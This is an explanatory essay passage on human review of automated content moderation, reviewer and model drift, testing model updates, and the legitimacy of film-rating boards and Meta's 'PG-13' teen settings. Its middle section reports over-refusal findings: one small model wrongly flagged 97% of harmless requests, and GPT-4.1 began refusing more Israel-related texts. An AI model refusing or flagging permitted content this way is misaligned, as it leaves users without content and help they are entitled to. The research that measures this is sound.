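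A human reviewer can also make a good system worse. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 60% of the errors and mistakenly reverses 4% of the correct decisions. That fixes 30 errors but creates 38 new ones, leaving 58. In general, review helps only if *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. The reviewer therefore has to be more careful when the machine is more accurate.

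Now suppose the same reviewer checks only the 100 most doubtful decisions, which contain 40 of the 50 errors. The reviewer corrects 24 of the errors and wrongly changes about two of the 60 correct decisions. About 28 errors remain, half as many as when the reviewer checked all 1,000 decisions, with a tenth of the work. This is the best argument for Australia's targeted checks, as long as somebody also samples the other 900 decisions to find out what the targeting misses.

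*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled the results of 106 experiments and found a related pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. But where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either. An override should therefore help most where the reviewer has information that the system lacks, such as what a slang word means in a particular town.

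The evidence also doesn't favour removing the human. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received an algorithm's risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. The assessments didn't significantly improve the judge's bail decisions, but automatically following the algorithm's recommendations would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge's.

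Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. Others are to explain a decision, take responsibility for it or treat the people affected with respect. They want lawmakers to specify which of these jobs the person has, since each needs different training and powers. Their argument is a good reason not to judge an override only by its effect on accuracy. But it doesn't show that an override makes the system safe, because a moderator can explain a wrongful removal politely without reversing it.

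Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it publicly and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. A platform could gather this evidence by giving moderators sample posts for which the right decision is already known, attaching deliberately wrong recommendations to some of them, and publishing how often the moderators caught the errors.

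It could also change what the machine shows them. Because the BBFC's tool for the HBO Max catalogue only flags scenes, an examiner has no proposed rating to defer to. The examiner could still miss a scene the software failed to flag, so the BBFC would need someone to watch some titles in full without the flags.

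## How reviewers and models drift from their own standard

Both the machine and the person who overrules it have to apply a rule the same way from one year to the next. *Reviewer drift* is a gradual or sudden change in how a reviewer, human or machine, applies a rule that has not changed. Drift is a departure from the reviewer's own past decisions, not from the correct answer, so a moderator who has always misread the rule on satire the same way makes many mistakes but hasn't drifted.

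Appeals don't reliably catch drift, because the people who hear them may become stricter along with the original reviewers.

### Changes that look like drift

Suppose a film board gave an 18 rating to 40% of the horror films it rated in 2015, but to only 30% in 2025. Its examiners may have become more lenient. But the board may also have published a looser rule, film-makers may have submitted milder films, or the board may have surveyed the public and deliberately relaxed its approach. If it rates only 50 horror films a year, the difference may also be due to chance.

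| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Random disagreement | Reviewers who judge the same cases twice in quick succession also change some decisions, about equally often in each direction |
| Announced rule change | Decisions change from the date of the new rule, and only in the cases it covers |
| Different content | Old cases still get their old ratings |
| Deliberate adjustment to public opinion | Old cases get new ratings, and surveys, minutes or instructions explain why |
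| Drift | Old cases get new ratings more often than chance would explain, and nobody decided on a change |

The most useful test for drift is to have reviewers judge old cases again without knowing the earlier result, because the content is then the same. This test can't separate drift from a deliberate adjustment, since the old film gets a new rating either way. Telling them apart requires the institution's records, which outsiders often can't see. When Meta lowered its removal thresholds in October 2023, its published rules stayed the same, so the change would have looked like drift to a user who had only those rules, even though Meta's staff knew it was deliberate.

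### Ratings creep in American films

Critics of American film ratings complain of *ratings creep*, meaning that each rating now allows more violence, sex and swearing than it used to. In 2004 Kimberly Thompson of the Harvard School of Public Health and Fumie Yokota tested this on 1,906 films released from 1992 to 2003. They compared the official ratings with content descriptions from two independent services, Screen It! and Kids-in-Mind. Thompson concluded that films contained significantly more violence, sex and profanity on average than films with the same rating a decade earlier (Harvard Gazette, 2004). Violence and sex increased in PG films, all three increased in PG-13 films, and sex and profanity increased in R films (*HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*, The Harvard Crimson).

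However, the average violence of films with a given rating can rise without any change in the raters' standard. Suppose films score from 0 to 10 for violence, and raters always give a PG-13 to those from 3 to 6. If film-makers who used to aim for a 4 start aiming for a 5.5, the average PG-13 film becomes more violent.

*The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, a later study of 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006, has better evidence on this point. It reports that violent films that would once have been rated R increasingly got a PG-13. More violent film-making alone would not shift the boundary between the two ratings. The study found no such change for sex, so the evidence for creep is strongest for violence in PG-13 films, where the two studies agree. Perez's *A Content Analysis of the MPAA* found no hard evidence of creep over 40 years, but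 it is an undergraduate thesis and carries less weight.

Jack Valenti, who developed the rating system in 1968, called the Harvard study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society was the same in every decade. His objection is serious because CARA's raters are supposed to predict what most parents would think. If parents in 2003 minded a fist fight less than parents in 1992 did, a rater who rated it more leniently was still following the rule. But Valenti's argument needs evidence that parents had relaxed, and more about violence than about sex. Measuring the content of films can't provide that evidence, but researchers could get it by showing the same old films to parents every few years and checking whether the parents' ratings changed as much as the raters' did.

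### The BBFC's regular consultations

Every four to five years, the BBFC asks the public about its standards and then rewrites its guidelines, according to its *Our new Classification Guidelines are here* (2024). The 2009 guidelines drew on the views of more than 8,700 people, and the 2024 guidelines on the views of 12,000.

When the BBFC announced its 2009 guidelines, its director pointed out that public opinion doesn't always become more relaxed (BBFC, 2009). The 2024 guidelines are stricter in some areas and more lenient in others. Intense violence may now lead to a higher rating in every age category, according to The Press and Journal. Words with sexual connotations may also raise a rating, because parents worried about children repeating them. But occasional cannabis use no longer raises a rating automatically if the film doesn't make it look glamorous (Eye For Film, *New BBFC guidelines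 published*, 2024).

The BBFC publishes these changes, so drift that could have gone unnoticed becomes an announced rule change. Between consultations, its chief executive, president and vice-presidents meet about once a month to discuss policy and difficult ratings. The BBFC has published minutes of these meetings since April 2016 (*Statutory Classifiers Minutes*). If examiners start treating a type of scene differently, the minutes may show whether anyone decided that they should.

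New guidelines don't by themselves change the ratings of old films. Until 2008, a distributor who resubmitted an identical video to the BBFC could only get its existing rating, however outdated. Some distributors added or cut material just to get around this. Since 14 April 2008, the BBFC has rated resubmitted videos under its current guidelines unless the distributor chooses to rely on the old rating, as its *New flexibility regarding previously classified video works* explains. This should work well for ratings that now look too strict, but distributors have little reason to seek a new rating for a film whose old one now looks too lenient.

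Consultation keeps the rules close to public opinion, but it doesn't show whether examiners apply them consistently. The BBFC could test that by taking a sample of films from 2019 and asking examiners who hadn't seen them to rate them under the guidelines in force at the time. With two examiners for each two-hour film, 100 films would take 400 hours of viewing.

To keep ratings current, the Australian Government's *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (2025) proposes allowing a rating to change after release, with a public record of the old one, and creating an advisory council of community members. It also proposes "single touch" classification, under which a title would get a new rating only if its content changed. This conflicts with the aim of keeping ratings current, because a rating can become outdated even when the film stays the same.

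Some companies also told the Australian review that results could depend on who sat on the Classification Board. The review doesn't establish whether they were right, but a change of members could alter a board's decisions even if each member's standard stayed the same.

### How people's standards change when violations become rare

Individual reviewers can also drift because of what they have recently seen. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%, and they began calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The students who kept seeing the original mix didn't change their answers.

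Six further experiments varied the task:

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer | Participants still widened their idea of blue |
| They told participants to be consistent, and offered some of them a chance at $10 for it | The same |
| The share of blue dots fell suddenly instead of gradually | The same |
| Blue dots became more common | Participants narrowed their idea of blue |
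| Participants looked for threatening faces, which became rarer | They began to see neutral faces as threats |
| Participants looked for unethical research proposals, which became rarer | They rejected more of the ambiguous proposals |

The last experiment is the closest to content review. The researchers asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short proposals. In one ambiguous proposal, scientists would give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students became more likely to reject the ambiguous ones.

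A platform could create the same conditions by accident. If its software gets better at removing obvious threats, its human reviewers will see fewer of them and may start treating rude jokes as threats. Conversely, after years of increasingly violent films, film raters may see a moderately violent fight as mild, which would cause ratings creep even if parents' views stayed the same. Both are guesses, since the participants were students in a laboratory and not professionals with written guidelines.

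Telling people whether each answer is right reverses the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online. When blue dots became rare, participants again called more dots blue without feedback, but fewer with it. The likely reason is that when targets are rare, most mistakes are false alarms, and people who see those mistakes become more cautious about reporting a target. A platform that gave its moderators constant feedback might therefore get fewer wrongful removals but more missed violations, so it would need to measure both.

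Software may respond differently from people. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a very small neural network on a similar sequence in which one category became rare. The network didn't widen the rare category. It found only 61% of the rare items, but 99% of the items it put in that category belonged there. A large language model might behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a machine and the person checking it will drift in the same direction.

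### What Reddit's moderation logs measure

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities, covering the five years to November 2022. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators took conflicting actions on the same post or comment. About one case in seven was disputed, and almost half of those involved an automated moderator.

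Many of the automated decisions came from crude word filters. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics searched for the letters "tren". In disputed cases, bots that acted first removed the content 95% of the time, while humans who acted first approved it 69% of the time.

The study measures disagreement rather than drift. Two reviewers, human or automated, can disagree for years while each stays consistent. For example, a bot with a fixed word list might make the same mistake every day, and a moderator might correct it every day. To find drift, researchers would need to compare the same moderator's rulings on nearly identical comments at different times.

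When one human moderator in the logs reversed another, the one who made the reversal had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. If the experienced moderators left, there might be nobody to make those corrections, and the community's decisions could change over time. The communities in the study volunteered to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so the one-in-seven figure may not apply to Reddit as a whole.

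### Model updates

A company that buys access to a language model to review content doesn't fully control that model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes *version drift*, in which the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from *product drift*, in which it replaces or removes the model behind a name. After either change, an earlier audit no longer describes the model in use, and no one can tell this from the audit alone.

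The largest measured differences between model versions come from the review of research papers, not from content moderation. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had different versions of AI models review the same two dozen papers. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 92% of the papers worth accepting and Opus 5.5 rated 12% worth accepting. Across several changes to the instructions and software, no single model's acceptance rate moved by more than 25 percentage points, while the gap between older and newer versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

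A newer model may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models that mark essays and found that all five version updates changed how severely the model marked, but in no consistent direction.

Moderation decisions may be more stable. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that models mostly made the same decisions about the same posts but differed systematically in the labels they chose. For example, Gemini 3.5 labelled many posts as merely rude that Gemma 4 had labelled as intolerance or threats. On a platform that removes threats but allows rudeness, switching between these models would change which posts stay up.

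A model's refusals can change without any announcement. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues kept asking chatbots to repeat the same 3,121 Wikipedia texts. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more of the content related to Israel. The texts hadn't changed, so they can't explain the rise. The researchers suggest that it may be connected with concern about the war in Gaza, but they couldn't see whether anyone at OpenAI had decided on it, so it could be either drift or a deliberate adjustment. The study measured whether a chatbot would repeat a text, not whether a platform would remove it.

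Choosing a model with a date in its name may not prevent drift. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-4o as an evaluator that produced a strong effect in May 2026 and none in June, although the instructions and the dated model name were identical. The paper infers that OpenAI silently updated the model, but this is one case and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

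Older kinds of moderation software change too. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of research, reports that scores from Perspective API, a tool that rates how toxic a text is, varied significantly between evaluation periods. It also warns of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model that is trained on a new policy loses some of what it learned before.

### Wording, slang and recycled decisions

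The same model can make different decisions depending on how a company presents its policy, even when the policy's meaning stays the same. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested small language models on harmless requests designed to look dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of them. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning lowered this to 49%. Keeping the original wording but swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" lowered it to 33%. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrongly flagged between 16% and 24% throughout.

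Larger models are less sensitive to the form of the prompt, but *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) still found some effect in them. In its tests, accuracy on hate speech was about five percentage points higher when the policy was written in a style suited to human annotators. An employee who tidies up the policy text may therefore change thousands of decisions while believing the rule is the same. Moving a classifier's threshold also changes its decisions without changing the published rule.

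New slang makes a classifier less accurate even if nobody changes the system. If an ordinary word becomes a slur in the spring, a classifier trained the previous winter will keep giving it a low score and will miss more violations each month. Strictly speaking, the content has changed and the classifier hasn't drifted, but the harm to the people insulted is the same. Re-running old cases can't detect this problem because the old posts don't use the word in its new sense, so the company also needs people to check a fresh sample of posts regularly.

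Training a model on its own past decisions could make an existing bias worse. Suppose a classifier wrongly removes a tenth of the posts that quote a slur to complain about it. Unless someone corrects these decisions, the posts enter the next training set as examples of violations. The new version may then remove more such posts, which become further examples. The company can break the cycle by training on a random sample of posts labelled by people who haven't seen the model's decisions.

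### Re-running 1,000 settled cases

The simplest way to detect a change in a model is to rerun old cases. *RADE* (2026) proposes testing each update on a fixed set of cases and calculating the share whose outcome changes. It also recommends using fresh cases.

Suppose a platform's language model decides one million doubtful posts a day. The company picks 1,000 of them at random, has people settle the right answer for each, and records what the model did. It then runs an updated version on the same posts, with these invented results:

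| | New version removes | New version leaves up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version removed** | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| **Old version left up** | 50 | 650 | 700 |
| **Total** | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

The outcome changed for 80 posts, or 8%. Anyone tracking only total removals would have seen a rise from 300 to 320, because most of the changes cancelled out.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how much more two reviewers agree than they would by chance. It is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict.

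1. The two versions agreed on 270 + 650 = 920 posts, so the observed agreement is 0.92.
2. The old version removed 30% of posts and the new one 32%. If they had chosen posts independently, they would have agreed on (0.30 × 0.32) + (0.70 × 0.68) = 0.572 of them.
3. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been: (0.92 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.81.

For comparison, Hu had two AI judges from different companies label 150 test items, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.92. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but 0.81 is unimpressive for two versions of the same moderator.

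Kappa is especially useful when removals are rare. Suppose the old and new versions each remove 20 posts in 1,000, but only ten of those posts are the same. The two versions agree on 98% of posts, but the new one leaves up half of the posts the old one removed, and kappa is only 0.49.

The company also has to find out how much of the change is random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites tests from 2023 in which the same version of a model contradicted itself on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. The company can measure this variation by running the old version twice. If 25 posts change between those runs, the update probably caused most of the 80 changes, but if 70 change, random variation could account for nearly all of them. The direction of the changes also helps, because random variation should move about as many posts one way as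 the other. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

A change isn't necessarily a mistake, so the company compares the 80 posts with the settled answers:

| | New version is right | New version is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Newly removed** | 15 | 35 |
| **Newly left up** | 20 | 10 |

The update corrected 35 mistakes and made 45 new ones, so overall accuracy fell by only one percentage point. But 35 of the new mistakes were wrongful removals, which would amount to 35,000 a day across a million daily posts. Given the sample size, the true number is probably between about 24,000 and 46,000. The company can scale up the result only because it chose the posts at random. A test set of old appeals would contain unusually difficult cases and could greatly exaggerate the daily number of changes.

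### Why software is easier to test but riskier to change

Software can reclassify 1,000 old posts in far less time than examiners need to watch 100 films. Its earlier decisions also don't influence the new ones, provided the test posts haven't entered its training data. The company should therefore keep the test set away from the people who train the model and replace some of the posts regularly. If it buys the model, it should run the test on a fixed schedule, because it may not hear about every update.

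Australian officials compare a classification tool's ratings with the Classification Board's own. If the two disagree more over time, either the tool or the Board may have changed. Officials could check whether the tool has changed by running it again on titles it has already rated.

The disadvantage of software is that one change can affect every decision at once. If one of 200 human reviewers becomes stricter, only about 0.5% of decisions are at risk, and colleagues may notice. In the example above, the update would wrongly remove 35,000 more posts on its first day. If the platform used the same model to review appeals, many users whose posts were wrongly removed would probably lose their appeals too.

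A company can limit the damage by introducing an update gradually. It can first run the new version alongside the old one without acting on the new version's decisions, and then let the new version decide 1% of posts. At that stage, the update in the example would cause about 350 new wrongful removals a day instead of 35,000. The company should also keep the old version ready in case it needs to switch back, though it may be unable to do so if an outside provider has withdrawn that version.

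## What makes a content decision legitimate

A decision-maker has *legitimacy* when the people affected have reason to accept its decisions, including ones they think are wrong. Even if a platform can show that its model decides consistently and gets most posts right, its users may still ask why the company should decide at all.

### Accuracy, legality and popularity

If a stranger hacked into YouTube's moderation system and removed 1,000 videos that violated its rules, every decision would be accurate, but nobody would have a reason to accept the stranger's authority. A court, by contrast, can get a case wrong and still have the right to decide later ones.

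A decision can also be lawful without being legitimate. American law generally lets Meta remove posts under its own rules, but that gives users little reason to think Meta should have so much control over public debate. Conversely, CARA has no legal power over films, yet most American parents use its ratings.

People can easily mistake popularity for legitimacy because they tend to approve of bodies that agree with them. Most of the public submissions on *Gender Queer* opposed the book's rating, but the Classification Review Board could still legitimately keep it because its job was to apply the classification rules.

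Legitimacy matters most to the side that loses. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of *Bush v. Gore*, in which the US Supreme Court settled the disputed presidential election of 2000. People complied quickly, and the court's standing did not measurably fall.

Pan and colleagues also distinguish perceived from deserved legitimacy. *Perceived legitimacy* is whether people accept an authority, which researchers can measure with a survey. *Deserved legitimacy*, which political theorists call normative, is whether the authority meets a standard that justifies accepting it. A secretive board can be highly trusted because nobody knows how badly it works. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses the word in the perceived sense and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a crisis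 of legitimacy if the public did not recognise its right to govern.

### Five sources of legitimacy

People give several kinds of reason for accepting a content decision. A body can have one of them and still lack something important.

| Source | Reason to accept the decision | A body that has it | What that body lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawful authority** | The law gave them the power | Maryland's film censors before 1965 | A quick and fair way to challenge them |
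| **Expertise** | They know the subject | Librarians on a Texas school library council | A vote |
| **Representation** | People like us decided | CARA's parent raters | Legal power over films |
| **Fair procedure** | They listened and applied the rules evenly | The Oversight Board | A public mandate, since Meta created it |
| **Public reasons** | They explained why | A language model that explains every removal | Any guarantee that the explanation is the real one |

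Tom Tyler, an American professor of law and psychology, developed the best-known account of fair procedure by studying how people respond to authorities such as the police and courts. It has four main parts:

- **voice**, a chance to give one's side before the decision;
- **neutrality**, the same rules for everyone, applied to the facts;
- **respect**, treatment that takes the person and their rights seriously;
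- **trustworthy motives**, signs that the decision-maker is sincerely trying to do the right thing.

When Facebook deleted Francie Latour's post about a racist attack on her sons, it gave her no chance to explain the post beforehand. The message she received gave no sign that anyone had thought about her situation.

Research on procedural justice suggests that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when an authority gives reasons they understand. But Pan and colleagues note that, for many people in Tyler's procedural justice research, legitimacy amounted to getting the outcome they wanted. In an online experiment, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios also found that adding an appeal did not make automated moderation seem fairer. A company might use a polite procedure to make people accept bad decisions, so a legitimate procedure also has to correct mistakes.

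Abiri further objects that good procedure can justify how Meta moderates but can't explain why Meta should hold that power. He wants public institutions to help set the rules for platforms and AI models. That would give the rules a clearer mandate, but it would also bring back the danger that officials suppress speech they dislike, as the Llano County dissenters thought had happened with library books.

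How much justification a body needs should depend on what it can do to people. CARA can only attach a rating to a film. A platform can put someone out of business by closing their account, so it needs more than a plausible claim to represent the public.

### What trust surveys measure

Film boards often cite surveys as evidence that the public accepts them. The BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* reports the results of its 2023 consultation, and a later survey for the BBFC asked parents about streaming services. CARA's latest figures come from the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents’ Views on Movie Ratings* (2026).

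| | BBFC consultation, 2023 | BBFC streaming survey, 2025 | CARA survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who commissioned it** | BBFC | BBFC | CARA |
| **Who ran it** | We Are Family | OnePoll | PSB Insights |
| **Who took part** | 12,000 people across Britain and Northern Ireland | 2,000 parents with a streaming subscription | 1,502 parents who had recently watched a film |
| **Main finding** | 90% of parents trust the ratings all or most of the time | 73% chose the BBFC's ratings as the most trustworthy of three systems | 91% find the ratings helpful and 83% find them accurate |

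The boards paid for all three, which let them influence the questions, though it doesn't make the answers false. The 73% may partly reflect familiarity, because 90% of the parents recognised the BBFC's ratings while only 41% and 38% recognised the two alternatives. The 2023 consultation was more demanding because the researchers used 33 feature films, 28 trailers and 151 clips, so some participants could react to actual content instead of a general idea of the BBFC. In that consultation, 87% of parents said they agreed with the ratings all or most of the time.

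The BBFC also commissioned a study of anime with ten online focus groups and a survey of 2,001 people. Audiences agreed with the board's ratings in nine cases out of ten, according to Anime News Network (2025). Measuring agreement comes closer to testing accuracy than asking about trust does.

In CARA's survey, 83% of parents called the ratings accurate, but only 43% thought PG-13 was a suitable rating for a film containing the F-word. CARA's rules normally allow one use of the word at that rating. The parents may have accepted the system despite disliking one of its rules, which would be good evidence of legitimacy, or they may not have known the rule. Parents may also be moving towards CARA's position, since only 26% thought PG-13 suitable in a 2015 survey for the Motion Picture Association.

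Another result suggests a weakness in CARA's appeals. Of the 1,502 parents, 220 had seen a film in the past year that they thought had the wrong rating. Of those, 72% complained that a rating was too soft and 12% that one was too harsh. The Appeals Board hears only from distributors seeking a softer rating, so it can't correct the ratings that most of these parents complained about.

None of the figures above shows whether people who disagree with a rating still think the board should make the decision. PSB Insights could have asked the 220 parents this, and the answer would reveal more about legitimacy than overall satisfaction does.

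### Criticism of CARA

CARA is a division of the Motion Picture Association, whose members include Disney, Netflix, Sony, Universal and Warner Bros. The studios therefore control the organisation that rates their films. CARA keeps its raters' identities private. Kirby Dick hired a private investigator to identify them for his 2006 documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated*, in which he accused CARA of treating the big studios more leniently than independent film-makers.

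CARA mainly replies that parents from outside the industry choose the ratings. According to the Motion Picture Association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), a rater must have a child aged 5 to 15 when joining. Raters can serve for up to seven years or until their youngest child turns 21, so a few may no longer have a child under 18.

*Instagram's Borrowed Credibility*, an article by the American technology policy group Public Knowledge, defends keeping CARA's raters anonymous as a way to prevent outside influence. This is a good reason, since a studio with an expensive film has a lot to gain from lobbying them. But anonymity also stops outsiders from checking whether a rater has a conflict of interest. CARA could let an independent auditor check the raters' backgrounds without publishing their names.

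Most members of the Appeals Board come from the film industry, and appeals are rare. The same article presents appeals too favourably when it calls the board independent and says that film-makers frequently contest ratings.

The accusation that CARA is lenient toward studios is harder to settle. If studio films get less restrictive ratings than independent films with similar content, CARA may be biased, but the studios may also be better at cutting a film to fit a rating. To test for bias, researchers could ask parents who don't know CARA's decisions to rate the finished versions of both kinds of film. If CARA's ratings were more lenient than the parents' only for studio films, that would be strong evidence of bias.

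A small board also has trouble representing a country. CARA employs ten raters. Even if it chose them at random, a view held by one parent in ten would be absent from the group about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Australia's 1995 classification law requires the government to consider whether the Classification Board broadly represents the community, but that board is small enough to have the same problem. The BBFC avoids this problem by consulting thousands of people about its guidelines and leaving individual films to professionals.

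### The dispute over "PG-13" on Instagram

On 14 October 2025, Meta announced that Instagram accounts for under-18s would be "guided by" the PG-13 film rating. Teenagers would get this setting automatically and need a parent's permission to leave it. Meta would hide or stop recommending posts with strong language, risky stunts or marijuana paraphernalia. It would use artificial intelligence to decide which posts to restrict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Instagram Adds Tighter ‘PG-13’ Content Restrictions for Teens* (2025).

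Meta had some evidence of parents' support. The current version of its announcement, *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), reports that parents had supplied more than three million ratings of Instagram content. In a September test of posts recommended to teenagers, fewer than 2% of the posts drew objections from most parents. However, a post that 40% of parents found unsuitable would not have counted toward that 2%. The test also covered only recommended posts, so it could not measure how many harmless posts Meta had hidden.

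The MPA objected the same day. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, said that Meta had not contacted the association and that the claimed connection with film ratings was inaccurate (Motion Picture Association's *MPA Statement on Instagram Using the PG-13 Rating* (2025)). Two weeks later, in a cease-and-desist letter to Meta, the MPA argued that CARA's parents watch and discuss whole films, while Meta appeared to rely heavily on automation (Ortutay's *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'* (2025)). Meta answered that it had never meant to suggest a partnership.

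The MPA was protecting its trademark as well as parents. *How Instagram's 'PG-13' branding for teens unraveled* (Jacobs and Holtermann, 2026) reports a warning from the MPA's lawyer that people disappointed by Meta's software would begin to doubt film ratings too. The worry was reasonable, because a parent who finds something awful on a "PG-13" account may not know or care which organisation missed it.

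Film rules also don't always suit short videos. If Instagram allowed the F-word once in every 15-second clip, as CARA normally does in a whole PG-13 film, a teenager could hear it 480 times in two hours. Meta decided not to recommend clips with strong swearing to teenagers, but it didn't hide them completely. It was also stricter than the film raters about stunts. Tom Cruise can ride a motorcycle off a cliff in a PG-13 film, but Meta avoids recommending amateur stunts that a teenager might copy.

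By late December Meta had changed its wording to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". The two sides met a mediator in February and announced a settlement on 31 March 2026, with these terms from 15 April:

- Meta would substantially reduce its references to PG-13 when describing teen accounts.
- Meta would add a disclaimer that the MPA neither rates Instagram content nor endorses its settings.
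- The disclaimer would also say that Meta's systems "are not the same as a movie ratings board".
- Meta could use a shorter version where space was limited.

The agreement did not change what teenagers could see. Meta soon extended the same settings to more countries (Meta, *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings*, 2026). In August, as part of an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states, Meta also agreed to improve its age estimates to keep teenagers in age-appropriate accounts (PBS, *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, 2026).

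### Can a board lend its label to software?

The BBFC already lets companies that use software apply its ratings. At the start of their partnership, Netflix planned to produce BBFC ratings by tagging content manually and running the tags through an algorithm, according to the BBFC (2019). The BBFC audits some of Netflix's content each month. Prime Video joined a similar scheme in 2025 after a 12-month trial, and the BBFC regularly trains Prime Video's staff.

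The BBFC agreed to lend its name to Netflix's and Prime Video's ratings, the companies apply its published guidelines, and it can check their work. Meta's use of PG-13 lacked all three. The BBFC also wrote its guidelines for films and series, which Netflix and Prime Video rate, whereas Meta had to adapt film rules to much shorter videos. Regular figures on how often the BBFC disagrees with the companies' ratings in its audits would help parents judge whether those ratings deserve the label.

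It is important to check whether a rating system works because a familiar label can change what parents do before anyone knows. In a survey for the BBFC, 77% of parents said its involvement made them more confident in Netflix's ratings. The BBFC's *Parents twice as concerned about children’s online safety than their physical health* describes another survey, from March 2026, of 2,000 parents with children aged 12 to 17, in which 86% said they would support a formal partnership between the BBFC and social media platforms, and 73% said they would be more likely to let their child use social media if one existed.

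The BBFC wants this role and has asked the government to extend cinema standards to social media. But the parents were reacting to a proposal and had not tried the system. If a platform used the label while its software still missed harmful posts, more parents would let their children see those posts. An Idaho mother told Jacobs and Holtermann that the familiar term "PG-13" made parents more comfortable, "whether we should be or not".

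### Does a legitimate board make its tool legitimate?

Australian law goes further than a shared label, because it counts an approved tool's decisions as the Classification Board's own. Someone could use this to defend the tools:

1. The Classification Board is legitimate.
2. The law treats the tool's decisions as the Board's decisions.
3. Therefore, the tool's decisions are legitimate.

The claim about the Board is reasonable because the government appoints its members under an Act of Parliament, they examine the work against published criteria, and a separate body can review their decisions. But these are reasons to accept decisions the Board itself has made, and they don't automatically apply to everything issued in its name.

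The claim about the law is true, but it leaves out how the tool reaches its decisions. Legal status allows a publisher to sell a game with the tool's rating and the authorities to enforce that rating. It doesn't mean that anyone has looked at the game, considered its context or noticed any wrong answers from the developer.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that the tool shares the features that make the Board legitimate, or that something else adequately replaces them. The IARC tool has some of these features, since it has lawful authority and its questionnaire contains some of the rating boards' expertise. But it can't exercise the judgement of someone who has played the game.

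Supervision could replace some of that judgement. A minister can legitimately let staff answer routine letters if she gives them instructions, checks their work and takes responsibility for mistakes. But officials checked only about 1% of the IARC tool's decisions in 2024–25. For the rest, the Board can't say whether it would have given the same rating.

A better defence of the tools than the Board's reputation is that an elected Parliament authorised them and could abolish them, which gives them a democratic mandate of their own. That mandate and a decent audit may be enough for the age rating of an ordinary phone game, which officials can quickly correct. But refusing classification keeps a game from every adult in the country, so a person should examine the game first.

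### Experiments on who should decide

Pan and colleagues ran an experiment, published before ChatGPT appeared, on whether people care who makes a moderation decision. They collected 58 real Facebook posts and, after a preliminary survey, chose nine that divided opinion. They showed each of 93 American Facebook users four decisions, supposedly made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of users. The researchers randomly assigned the posts and whether each stayed up. The decisions were invented, but participants learned this only at the end.

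After each decision, participants rated how satisfied they were, how much they trusted the decision-maker, how fair it was, whether Facebook should keep using it and whether it should have the authority to decide. The five answers added up to a score between 5 and 25. At the end, participants compared the four decision-makers directly.

| Decision-maker | Score compared with the average | Most trustworthy | Most impartial |
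|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert panel** | +1.1 | 41% | 28% |
| **Paid contractor** | +0.1 | 14% | 9% |
| **Jury of users** | −0.6 | 28% | 18% |
| **Algorithm** | −0.7 | 30% | 51% |

The expert panel clearly did better than both the jury and the algorithm. The researchers had expected the jury to do best, because it is independent of Facebook and represents its users. The other differences were too small to establish with 93 participants. Half of the participants considered the algorithm the most impartial, but many participants accepted it only if humans oversaw it.

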